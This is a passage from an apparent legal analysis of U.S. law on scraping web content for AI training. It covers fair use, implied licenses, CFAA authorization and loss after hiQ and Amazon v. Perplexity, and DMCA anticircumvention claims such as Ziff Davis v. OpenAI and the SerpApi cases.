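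The second factor favored Meltwater, because the stories were factual and AP had already published them. The third factor weighed strongly against Meltwater, because it had taken between 4.5 and 61 percent of each article, and always the opening sentence, which reporters write to convey the heart of the story. Meltwater also did not show that it needed so much, since its service in Canada delivered only headlines. The fourth factor also weighed strongly against Meltwater, because AP already licensed excerpts to competing services, and Meltwater had won what it called a "mega-contract" away from an AP licensee.

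Meltwater also offered charts showing the tone of news coverage, the most frequent words and the countries where stories appeared. AP did not challenge these, and Judge Cote treated them as a separate service. Of Meltwater's services, the charts are the most similar to model training, since they measure patterns across many articles without republishing them. The ruling is therefore a weak precedent against training itself, though a stronger one against an AI product that answers questions with passages from the day's news.

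### Whether open publication implies a license

Meltwater's second defense was that AP had given it an implied license to copy by not requiring AP's licensees to use robots.txt, the file websites use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid.

An implied license is permission that a court infers from the parties' conduct. Several appeals courts recognize one only if the copier asked for the work, the author made and delivered it, and the author intended the copier to use it. Other courts are more flexible but still want evidence that the two sides had reached an understanding. Meltwater had not requested any articles and had essentially no contact with AP before the lawsuit.

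Judge Cote gave several other reasons for rejecting the defense. It would have made copyright owners responsible for preventing infringement. A missing robots.txt instruction doesn't indicate what a crawler may do with a page, and treating that as permission would have licensed every crawler, whether or not its use was fair. AP would also have had to keep updating its licensees' robots.txt files as its list of licensed crawlers changed. Requiring publishers to turn crawlers away to keep their rights would have made the web less open. Meltwater also reserved the right to ignore some robots.txt instructions.

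Two earlier courts had found implied licenses where search engines showed stored copies of web pages. In those cases the owners knew that the search engines would not store a page with a particular tag and would remove a copy on request. An AI developer that offered a well-known opt-out and honored it might have a better argument than Meltwater did, although showing people a stored page differs from training on it.

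Meltwater also claimed that AP's inaction had misled it. Judge Cote replied that AP had no duty to use a paywall, registration or robots.txt before it could enforce its copyright.

Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* (2013) warned that each part of the same reasoning could be used against ordinary search engines, and it described the rejection of the implied license as especially worrying. Judge Cote had partly answered this by pointing out that a crawler making fair use of a page does not need a license. The same is true of an AI developer whose training is fair use. If the training is not fair use, public access to the page does not give the developer permission.

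In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit cited *Meltwater* when it listed the remedies still available against scrapers. The case was a good fit because the scraper had lost on copyright over articles that anyone could read. A developer who cites *hiQ* in a copyright case should expect the other side to point to this citation.

### What lawful access adds to a fair use defense

Lawful access under *hiQ* does not distinguish legitimate sources from pirate ones. A pirate site that offers free downloads to everyone requires no password, so by the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, downloading a stolen novel from it is probably not hacking. Anthropic's problem was that the site it downloaded from had no right to distribute the books. A newspaper's own page is a better source because the newspaper chose to put the article there, and a developer can prove that without *hiQ*.

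Opening a page also differs from buying a book. Anthropic owned its printed books and replaced each one with a single file. Loading a page does not give a scraper ownership of a copy, and the copy it saves is an additional one, so Judge Alsup's reasoning about the scans does not carry over to scraped pages. The scraper has a stronger argument on market harm. Saving a free article does not displace a sale the way pirating a book does, though the publisher may still lose license fees or readers.

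Lawful access removes one possible argument against a developer, but the developer must still prove that its purpose was transformative and that the market harm was not too great. In *Meltwater*, nobody accused the company of breaking into the sites it scraped, and it still lost on three of the four fair use factors.

Large crawls also pick up pirated material that other people have posted on open pages. Judge Alsup distinguished Anthropic's library from a case in which Google, while indexing the whole web, had copied images that other websites had pirated. A developer could use that distinction to defend copying a few pirated articles in a broad crawl, but could hardly use it to defend copying a dataset of pirated books such as Books3. The developer would also be better off deleting scraped pages once it no longer needs them for training, because an archive kept for any future purpose would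 resemble the library that Judge Alsup ruled against.

Judge Alsup discussed the source of Anthropic's copies at length and did not cite *hiQ*.

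## When access to a website becomes unauthorized after hiQ

The profiles hiQ copied were open to anyone with a browser. Site owners try to restrict access to many pages an AI developer might want by sending cease-and-desist letters, blocking IP addresses, testing whether visitors are human or requiring accounts. The *hiQ* opinion is fairly clear about whether ignoring or bypassing some of these measures makes access unauthorized, but it offers hardly any guidance on others.

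A site owner who sues under the CFAA must prove more than a lack of authorization. The defendant must also have accessed the computer and caused at least $5,000 in loss within a year, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The dispute in *hiQ* was about authorization, while two later cases, *Ryanair v. Booking.com* and *Amazon v. Perplexity*, depended on loss and on access.

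### From an open page to a paid account

The table shows where a scraper probably stands in the Ninth Circuit, starting with the easiest case.

| Barrier | Is scraping past it a CFAA violation? | Appeals court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probably not | *hiQ* |
| A letter telling the scraper to stop | Probably not | *hiQ* |
| IP block or rate limit | Probably not, but less certain | None that settles it |
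| CAPTCHA | Unclear | None |
| Free account | Probably, once the site has withdrawn permission | *Power Ventures* |
| Paid account | The same, and also if the scraper uses someone else's password | *Power Ventures*, *Nosal II* |

Under the reasoning of *hiQ*, nobody needs permission to open a public page, so a site's owner has no permission to withdraw by sending a letter. Judge Charles Breyer of the federal trial court in San Francisco took a different view in *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013). The company 3taps had copied classified ads from Craigslist's public pages. Craigslist sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked 3taps's IP addresses, and 3taps switched to other addresses and to proxy servers, which relay requests for someone else. Breyer reasoned that Craigslist had given everyone permission to use its site and could withdraw that permission from one visitor. The companies settled in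 2015, so the Ninth Circuit never reviewed the ruling. It is hard to reconcile with *hiQ*, since LinkedIn had also sent a letter and blocked addresses.

A judge in Delaware reached much the same result as *hiQ*. The Irish airline Ryanair sued five online travel agencies for scraping its site to sell its flights. It had written to them, and it alleged that they had also evaded Shield, its program for blocking scrapers. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge William Bryson restated his earlier holding that anyone can open every page of Ryanair's site except the final payment page, so the agencies' access to the open pages was not "without authorization".

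The law is less settled on IP blocks and rate limits (caps on how many requests one visitor may send). The Ninth Circuit remarked in a footnote in *Power Ventures* that getting around an IP block would not by itself make access unauthorized, because blocked visitors may not know about the block or may think that someone else on their network caused it. An IP block also shuts out only one visitor, as a cease-and-desist letter does. A rate limit applies to everyone and restricts how fast people can read a page, without closing it to anyone. These points favor the scraper, but a company that rotates through thousands of addresses knows that the site is trying to keep it out, and *hiQ* left open whether such blocks count as gates.

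Ryanair also sued under a separate CFAA clause on access with intent to defraud, where concealment may matter more. Proskauer noted that a ruling in that case dealt with evasive measures such as spoofed email addresses and rotating IP addresses.

A CAPTCHA, such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of photographs, is the hardest barrier on the scale to classify. Like a password, it applies to everyone and keeps out whoever fails, but it does not check who the visitor is, and any person may pass. Orin Kerr, the law professor whose work the *hiQ* panel cited, has argued that a CAPTCHA only slows visitors down.

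Prosecutors have treated defeating a CAPTCHA as unauthorized access. In 2010 they charged the operators of Wiseguy Tickets, a ticket reseller, under the CFAA for using software that defeated Ticketmaster's CAPTCHAs. The trial judge refused to dismiss the charges, and the defendants pleaded guilty, so no appeals court examined the theory. The case predates *Van Buren* and *hiQ*. A scraper that defeats a CAPTCHA may separately violate section 1201, copyright law's ban on bypassing access controls.

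Whether using a free account violates the CFAA largely depends on whether the site has objected. A developer that registers in its own name and logs in has permission, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Power Ventures* that breaking a site's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Under the same decision, however, the site can withdraw that permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter. According to Kieran McCarthy, "Log-in plus cease-and-desist has almost always been a CFAA violation" (McCarthy, in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*).

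Judge Bryson took a similar approach to Ryanair's payment page, which required an account. He held that a travel agency could be liable for entering it after receiving Ryanair's letter, because the sign-up system "permits some users to create accounts but blocks others". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com* (2025) describes the ruling more broadly, as covering anything a member of the public could obtain with a free account. The group objects that journalists routinely scrape sites and use test accounts.

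The difference matters for sites that give an account to anyone with an email address. The *hiQ* panel thought that "authorization" implied admitting particular people, and such a site admits everyone. But the panel also gave username and password requirements as its example of an access rule. A court in the Ninth Circuit would probably give more weight to that example when deciding how to treat the post behind the login, item (c) in the earlier example.

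The same rules apply to paid accounts, except that unauthorized access is easier to recognize. A developer that enters a newspaper's archive with a subscriber's borrowed password, after the newspaper has shut it out, resembles the former employee in *Nosal II*. One that buys its own subscription and has a program download the archive has probably broken the newspaper's terms, but under *Van Buren* its motive does not make permitted access unauthorized. If the newspaper then cancels the subscription and the developer finds another way in, *Power Ventures* applies. No appeals court seems to have ruled on a subscriber who collects training data, or on paywalls that send the whole article to the browser and only hide it.

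### The $5,000 loss requirement

The CFAA lets private parties sue only if the violation involved one of a few kinds of harm. Most of these, such as physical injury, interference with medical care and threats to public safety, rarely result from scraping. Site owners therefore rely on showing a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The statute defines loss as the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, plus lost revenue and other costs caused by an interruption of service.

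Scraping usually leaves a site working as before. A newspaper whose articles end up in a training dataset may lose readers or license fees, but neither counts as loss unless the crawler interrupted the site's service. If a crawler overloads a small site until it goes down, the owner can claim the lost revenue and the repair costs. Prosecutors don't have to meet the $5,000 condition to charge someone with unauthorized access.

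Judges disagree about whether the cost of investigating and blocking a scraper, often the only expense a site owner can document, counts as loss under the CFAA. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit counted the time Facebook's employees spent on their response. But the Supreme Court later wrote in *Van Buren* that the definition of loss focuses on technological harms. Judge Breyer, who had decided *3Taps*, relied on that in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024). He dismissed X's CFAA claim against a research group that had studied hate speech on the site, because the cost of X's internal investigations was not a technological harm. *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, on Eric Goldman's blog, questioned whether *Power Ventures* was still good law after such rulings.

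The requirement decided Ryanair's case. By the time the jury deliberated in July 2024, Booking.com was the only defendant left. Judge Bryson had already rejected Ryanair's claim under the clause at issue in *hiQ*. He reasoned that the payment page held only what users typed in, such as credit card numbers, so a scraper obtained no information there. That reasoning would not help a developer that logs in to collect other people's posts.

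The jury found that Booking.com had violated two other clauses, one on access with intent to defraud and one on unauthorized access that causes damage. It put Ryanair's economic harm at exactly $5,000, the statutory minimum. McCarthy (2025), in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, thought the real harm could not have been exactly that amount and blamed a confusing jury instruction.

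On January 22, 2025, Judge Bryson overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not shown that Booking.com caused it enough loss, as Irish Legal News' *Judge overturns Ryanair’s US court win against Booking.com* (2025) reported. He acknowledged that the case might need a new trial if an appeals court disagreed with him about loss.

### The other federal circuits

Ryanair appealed to the Third Circuit, which also ruled on *Ross* and *UpCodes*. Ryanair contests the finding on loss, and Booking.com argues that it never violated the CFAA. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If it affirms on loss alone, it will not need to decide when access is unauthorized. Even Booking.com's broader argument mostly concerns a page behind a login.

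A recent Third Circuit decision suggests a narrow reading of the CFAA. In August 2025, the court held in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* that current employees who break workplace computer policies do not violate the statute unless they hack through a technical barrier. The case did not involve websites, though.

No federal appeals court appears to have rejected *hiQ* on public pages, but none outside the Ninth Circuit seems to have decided the question since *Van Buren*, so the lack of disagreement is weak evidence that they agree. The most likely source of a conflict is a 2003 opinion from the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts and several neighboring states. In *EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer*, a case about a program that copied tour prices from a travel company's website, the court said that an explicit statement on a site restricting access could establish a lack of authorization. The court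 made this remark in passing, and *Van Buren* has since weakened the argument that breaking a site's stated rules counts as hacking, but a publisher suing a scraper in Boston would still cite it.

The Delaware case also affects developers that buy their data. Judge Bryson let Ryanair sue the travel agencies over access by a vendor, Etraveli, on the theory that a company is liable if it directs, encourages or induces someone else's unauthorized access. The jury later found no conspiracy between Booking.com and Etraveli, but other plaintiffs can still use the theory. It poses little risk to an AI developer that downloads an existing archive, but more to one that pays a contractor to log in to a site that has told both of them to stay out. Moving the work abroad might not help, because Leonard Stark, the judge who first handled the case, held that Congress clearly meant the CFAA to apply outside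 the United States.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer, and its optional Assistant shops through the user's Amazon account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (text that identifies a program to a website), which would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and cease-and-desist letters, then sued in November 2025.

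On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Perplexity probably lacked authorization because Amazon had refused it access, even though customers had agreed to that access. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected computers and required it to delete the customer data its agent had collected from password-protected pages. As evidence of loss, she cited more than $5,000 that Amazon had spent responding to the agent, including detecting and blocking it (Payment Expert, 2026).

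McCarthy criticized Judge Chesney's order for concluding too quickly that Amazon could exclude the Assistant. The judge had not asked whether an AI agent is more like a browser or like a human assistant who uses a borrowed password. She had also recognized that *Van Buren* raises a question about technological harm, but resolved it in Amazon's favor without explaining why.

Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit had paused the order by March 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order never took effect.

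On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The result depended on how the data traveled, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes in detail:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon's server sends it to that browser.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
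3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser, which makes any further request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, as in *Van Buren*, and concluded that the user had entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help. Perplexity had not entered it merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

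Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive because they directed the Assistant's actions inside password-protected pages. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Perplexity compared the Assistant to ordinary browser features such as filling in a saved address. The judges also considered whether the Assistant itself could be the one gaining access. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. That word covers people and companies, but the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

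Judge Chesney's ruling had rested on *Power Ventures*, so the panel had to distinguish it. In that case, Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the court assumed, without much analysis, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. The panel found a closer parallel in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, where a browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but in both cases the company's servers did not communicate with the website's.

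The rule of lenity also favored Perplexity. The judges worried that if Perplexity were guilty of unauthorized access, its users could face criminal charges for helping. Amazon also lost under California's computer crime statute. That law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on who accessed the computer or caused the access. The judges thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon had argued, for instance, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

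If users are the ones who access Amazon under the decision, Amazon might have claims against them, for example under its terms of service. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's account of the ruling, thought that heavier use of such terms would expose people to legal risk in ordinary daily activities. But he also acknowledged that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that site owners need some legal power to keep out attackers.

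On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the panel's ruling should not "occupy the field" with so little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026)). The court rejected the request on September 10. The lawsuit continues in the trial court, where the panel's view of the evidence remains provisional. The panel did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had met the loss requirement.

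### Why browsing agents and training crawlers differ

The ruling helps companies whose agents work through the user's own browser. It helps companies less if they run the browser in their own data centers, because their servers contact the website directly. Cooley warns that agents carry more risk when they don't use the customer's computer as a relay.

The judges also left open whether an agent with more autonomy, or a developer with more control over it, could change the result. A user who asks for a particular toaster and watches the Assistant find it has plainly decided to visit Amazon. If the user only asks an agent to keep the household supplied, and the agent chooses the shops and logs in at night, it is harder to say that the user entered each site. Goldman thought the decision would push courts to examine what software providers do for their users, with an "undefined and currently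 invisible line" beyond which the provider becomes responsible.

A crawler that gathers training data does not raise this problem, because the developer's own or rented servers send the requests to the newspaper, and no user has asked for the page. The developer therefore accesses the newspaper's computer in the ordinary sense and cannot rely on the fact that protected Perplexity. This hardly matters for an openly readable article, since *hiQ* probably protects the developer anyway, but *Perplexity* gives the developer no defense for collecting posts behind a login.

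The two activities could overlap if a company trained on the pages its agent opens. Suppose a newspaper subscriber asks an assistant like Comet's to summarize an article behind a paywall, and the assistant sends a screenshot to the developer. By the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the subscriber, not the developer, accessed the newspaper's computer. If the developer used the screenshot for training, the newspaper would probably have no CFAA claim against it, but could still sue for copyright infringement.

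## Copyright law's ban on bypassing access controls

LinkedIn said it also had a claim against hiQ under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), but the Ninth Circuit did not consider it. Google and Reddit now argue that a scraper that imitates human visitors and switches IP addresses, as hiQ did, violates section 1201 of the DMCA. A scraper that wins with hiQ's argument under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) can therefore still face a serious DMCA claim over the same pages. After the Perplexity ruling, ZwillGen similarly noted that DMCA claims may be effective where CFAA claims are not.

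### What section 1201 forbids

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998, mainly to curb piracy of films, music and software. It forbids people to "circumvent" a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A companion clause forbids offering tools or services designed for that purpose.

Judge Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, quoted the statutory definitions. A measure "effectively" controls access if, in the ordinary course of its operation, it requires a visitor to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Entering a password applies information, and decrypting a DVD applies a process. The measure does not have to be hard to defeat. Circumventing it means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding or bypassing the measure, without the owner's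 authority.

A scraper that gets past an access control violates the section even if it copies nothing. Anyone injured by the violation can sue, not only the copyright owner. Courts have generally not required the owner to register the copyright first, which matters to bloggers and video creators, who rarely do. Statutory damages run from $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, rather than per work as in ordinary infringement. If a crawler bypassed a control separately for each of 10,000 articles, the minimum would be $2 million. Prosecutors can also bring charges over willful violations for commercial gain.

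Courts differ on whether fair use is a defense to bypassing access controls. The statute preserves fair use as a defense to infringement but does not list it as a defense to circumvention. In a 2001 case about software that decrypted DVDs, the Second Circuit concluded that section 1201 targets the bypassing itself, regardless of what people do with the work afterwards. The Federal Circuit, a specialized appeals court, held in a 2004 case about garage door openers that bypassing a control is illegal only if it has a reasonable connection to infringement. Under that rule, a developer whose training was fair use would have a good defense.

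In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a World of Warcraft bot, the Ninth Circuit rejected the Federal Circuit's rule but left open whether fair use might be a defense to circumvention. A developer sued in California could thus establish that training was fair use and still owe damages for bypassing access controls to reach the pages. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from section 1201. One covers text and data mining by researchers at nonprofit universities, on works that meet certain conditions, but commercial AI developers have no equivalent exemption.

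### robots.txt in Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI

Robots.txt is the weakest barrier that a publisher has tried to bring under section 1201. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and Mashable, had used the file to tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay off its sites. It sued OpenAI, alleging that GPTBot scraped them anyway.

On December 15, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed the section 1201 claim. He compared a robots.txt instruction to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn (Goldman, *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*). A crawler doesn't have to supply information or complete any process to open a page that robots.txt disallows. Stein added that disregarding an instruction is not circumvention.

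Ziff Davis asked to amend its complaint to allege that reputable companies set their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had reconfigured GPTBot to ignore the files after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Stein refused three days later. Even if all this was true, he wrote, the files impede a crawler only if its operator chooses to make it read and follow them. Several of Ziff Davis's other claims survived.

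Stein's reasoning is hard to dispute because compliance with robots.txt is voluntary by design. Goldman thought the claim overreached but regretted that the ruling depends so closely on the wording of section 1201, because that leaves open what robots.txt means for other claims, such as trespass.

### *Google v. SerpApi*

SerpApi runs automated Google searches and sells the results. Its customers include Nvidia, Adobe and Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). SerpApi advertises several uses for its service, including building datasets for machine learning.

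Google launched an anti-bot system, SearchGuard, in January 2025. *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, from the marketing news site PPC Land, explains how it works. SearchGuard sends a "challenge", a piece of JavaScript code, to browsers it does not recognize. An ordinary browser runs the code and returns the requested information without the user noticing. Systems that submit searches in bulk usually fail the challenge, and SearchGuard blocks them. Google alleged that SerpApi made its searches look human, and that it would solve a challenge once and share the resulting authorization with other browsers that had not solved one.

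Google sued SerpApi in the Northern District of California in December 2025, accusing it of bypassing SearchGuard and of selling a service that does so. On July 20, 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the whole complaint for two reasons.

The first was that many results pages, at least as Google described them, contain nothing that copyright protects. Google had described its results as compilations of publicly available information, often with a "Knowledge Panel", an information box that "may contain some copyrighted content". The judge held that SearchGuard does not control access to a protected work where the results contain no copyrighted content, and she permanently dismissed that part of the case.

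The second reason concerned pages that do contain protected material, such as a licensed photograph in a Knowledge Panel. An access control must operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google does not own the photographs. It argued that its licenses to display them implied permission to restrict access to them, but it had not described the terms of any license.

SerpApi lost most of its other arguments. Gonzalez Rogers held that Google could sue without owning the copyrights, that it had adequately alleged circumvention, and that the companion clause on services does not require a sale.

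Google filed an amended complaint on August 10, naming four sources of authority. PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* sets them out:

1. a contract with an unnamed licensing partner, which requires "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect millions of works from unauthorized access by third parties;
2. a contract with an unnamed content provider, which requires that third parties not be able to download its material;
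3. Google's agreement with Reddit, which bars Google from enabling others to extract the licensed content and exploit it commercially;
4. Google's own privacy policy, which promises to protect what users upload.

In its motion to dismiss the new complaint, SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had paraphrased the contracts instead of quoting them. SerpApi argued that a duty to prevent "unauthorized access" could mean only keeping hackers out of Google's internal servers. It also argued that if the ban on downloads meant what Google said, Google would breach the contracts every time a user saved an image. SerpApi pointed out that Google had given only two examples of protected content, photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays. The first dates from 1921 and is in the public domain. The second, from 1951, would have lost its protection unless someone had taken steps that Google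 did not mention.

On November 9, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the amended complaint, finding none of the four sources sufficient. She gave Google until November 30 to try again, or the dismissal would become permanent, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*. He stressed that she had not ruled SerpApi's scraping lawful.

Most of the copyrighted text on a results page comes from websites that Google crawled without a license, so Google cannot easily claim that the sites' owners authorized SearchGuard. Few other companies that might use section 1201 against scrapers have this problem to the same degree.

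### *Reddit v. SerpApi*

Reddit, whose discussion forums AI companies value as training data, sued SerpApi, Perplexity, Oxylabs and AWMProxy in Manhattan in October 2025. The lawsuit accuses SerpApi of scraping Google's results pages, which show extracts from Reddit posts, rather than Reddit's own site. The barrier at issue is again SearchGuard. According to data Reddit subpoenaed from Google, SerpApi opened more than 1.8 billion results pages containing Reddit material in thirteen days of July 2025.

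Perplexity runs an "answer engine" that searches the web and writes a reply. Reddit alleged that Perplexity used SerpApi to collect the extracts. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) said it had planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the post's content soon appeared in Perplexity's answers. Perplexity replied that the DMCA does not punish a company for merely buying scraped data, and called Reddit's theory a "daisy chain", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

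In its brief, SerpApi (2026) argued more broadly that Google's pages have no access control because they are "freely, publicly accessible," and that Reddit was trying to turn the DMCA into an anti-scraping statute. It described its service as automated retrieval of results that anyone can get by typing a query, without signing in. It also noted that users, not Reddit, write more than 99.99 percent of the site's content.

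Judge Paul Engelmayer largely rejected these arguments on July 31, 2026, eleven days after Google's first loss. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) gives the fullest account of his reasoning. He held that SearchGuard does not leave the results freely readable, because it distinguishes automated visitors from human ones. He compared it to a facial-recognition system that opens a house's door only to its residents. He also thought at least some of the extracts were long enough for copyright protection, because the rule against copyright in short phrases covers names and slogans of a few words.

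Engelmayer applied a looser test for authority than Gonzalez Rogers did. He held that a copyright owner need only have broadly authorized measures to control access, not SearchGuard in particular. Reddit's user agreement and its contract with Google, as Reddit described them, were enough. He distinguished the July ruling in California because Google had said little more than that it had licenses, whereas Reddit had described specific restrictions. But in November Gonzalez Rogers also rejected Google's reliance on its Reddit agreement. The two judges have therefore reached different conclusions about whether the same deal provides the authority for the same anti-bot system, perhaps partly because the complaints described the deal differently.

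Perplexity remains in the case because Reddit alleged that Perplexity itself set the search parameters and ran the searches. A developer that pays a scraper to collect pages to its specifications could face a similar claim. One that downloads a finished archive such as Common Crawl is in a safer position because it has not bypassed any access controls.

Engelmayer dismissed a claim under section 1201(b), which covers tools for defeating measures that restrict copying, because SearchGuard does not restrict copying once a visitor has the page. He did not decide whether Reddit had to show a connection to infringement, because he found one anyway. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Reddit still has to prove them.

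Reddit's case against Perplexity AI is about answering questions, not training, but section 1201 does not depend on why someone bypassed a control. Whitford (2026) wrote in *Reddit's US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading* that Engelmayer's broad interpretation could help plaintiffs in disputes over AI training. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* advises companies that license data to write the authority to deploy protective technology into the contract.

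### YouTube videos

Video creators have brought the same kind of claim directly against companies that train AI. Anyone can watch most YouTube videos without an account, but YouTube does not offer the general public a way to save the files. YouTube's servers send a video only after the YouTube player computes a changing code, often called the "rolling cipher". Download programs imitate the player and compute the code themselves.

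The company behind the comedy channel h3h3Productions and the owners of two golf channels sued Nvidia, Meta and ByteDance in late 2025, and Snap in January 2026. They allege that the defendants bypassed YouTube's protections to download videos in bulk for training AI models. One dataset at issue, HD-VILA-100M, consists of links and time stamps from about 3.3 million YouTube videos. A developer that uses it has to download each video from YouTube, so it cannot argue that someone else's crawler collected the data, as a user of Common Crawl can. None of these lawsuits has reached trial.

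The main legal question is whether the cipher controls access or only copying. Section 1201 bans bypassing access controls, but for copying controls it bans only the tools for bypassing them. Suno, an AI music company that record labels accuse of taking songs from YouTube, has argued that the cipher only prevents copying because the public can already play every video. A 2022 ruling points the other way. Yout, a service for saving YouTube videos, asked a federal court in Connecticut to declare that it did not violate section 1201. The judge dismissed the case, reasoning that viewers ordinarily never reach the file and that Yout's service bypassed the mechanism protecting it. Yout appealed to the Second Circuit.

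Suno's argument is stronger than SerpApi's in one respect. SearchGuard blocks bots from seeing the results, whereas the cipher lets everyone watch the video and only stops them from saving a copy.

### Whether an open page can have an access control

The scrapers' main argument resembles the reasoning in *hiQ*. They say that a page anyone can read has no gate, and that a site cannot create one by turning away visitors who use software. They also have a good precedent under section 1201, a 2004 case about printer cartridges called *Lexmark v. Static Control*. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and several nearby states, held that an authentication routine did not control access to a printer's program because anyone who bought the printer could read the program directly from its memory. The court compared the routine to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

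The platforms answer that anti-bot systems match the statutory definition of an access control. Every visitor's browser must return the right information before the page appears, even if human visitors don't notice, so there is no unprotected route to the page. They also argue that a work can be widely available and still be protected by an access control. Anyone can buy a DVD and a licensed player, yet courts have treated DVD encryption as an access control.

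*MDY v. Blizzard* supports both sides. The Ninth Circuit held that an anti-bot system called Warden controlled access to the live game world, even though any paying player could enter. It also held that Warden did not control access to the game's code or its individual images and sounds, because players could reach those on their own hard drives without encountering Warden. This suggests that a bot check on a newspaper's web page may count as an access control, unless the newspaper also publishes the same article somewhere without one.

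*hiQ* helps scrapers less than its language suggests. The panel was interpreting a phrase that Congress had left undefined, whereas section 1201 defines its term by how the measure operates. This may be why SerpApi did not cite *hiQ* in its New York brief and cited it on only one page of its August motion against Google. The policy concerns in *hiQ* apply better to section 1201. Like the statute in *hiQ*, section 1201 has criminal penalties, so a scraper could ask the court to apply the rule of lenity. It could also repeat the panel's warning about information monopolies.

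The platforms' reading, however, could make the DMCA too broad. Most modern pages run code in the browser before they display properly. If requiring a script's output is enough to count as an access control, a site could protect almost any page with a few lines of JavaScript, and the DMCA would become the general ban on scraping that the Ninth Circuit declined to find in the CFAA. SerpApi's lawyers observed that Google had named its system SearchGuard, "not CopyrightGuard". To show how far Google's claim could reach, SerpApi also calculated that it would owe $7.06 trillion at $200 for each of the searches Google complained of.

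Still, the platforms have the stronger textual argument, at least for challenges and CAPTCHAs. In a 2007 case over ticket-buying software, a federal judge in Los Angeles found that Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA was probably an access control. Although Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled against Google twice, she accepted that disguising bots as human visitors can be circumvention. Rate limits and blocks on particular IP addresses are harder to fit into the definition of an access control, because an ordinary visitor does not supply anything to get past them.

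The requirement of authority from the copyright owner therefore limits these claims more reliably than the openness of the page does. As PPC Land pointed out, a newspaper avoids the problem that defeated Google if its own staff wrote the article and its bot check stopped the crawler. Such checks are becoming common. Cloudflare, whose network many websites use, said it would block training crawlers by default on ad-supported pages of new domains from September 15, 2026. If an article is openly readable, the developer's position under section 1201 may depend on whether its crawler identified itself and left when a site turned it away.

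LinkedIn would have had a harder time winning a circumvention claim against hiQ. hiQ wanted mostly facts, which copyright does not protect, and LinkedIn does not own the copyright in the rest of a profile. Under Judge Gonzalez Rogers's approach, LinkedIn would have had to show that its members authorized it to keep bots away from their work, and a license to display a profile would not have been enough. Judge Engelmayer might have found that authorization in the user agreement.

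## Terms of service and state-law claims against scrapers

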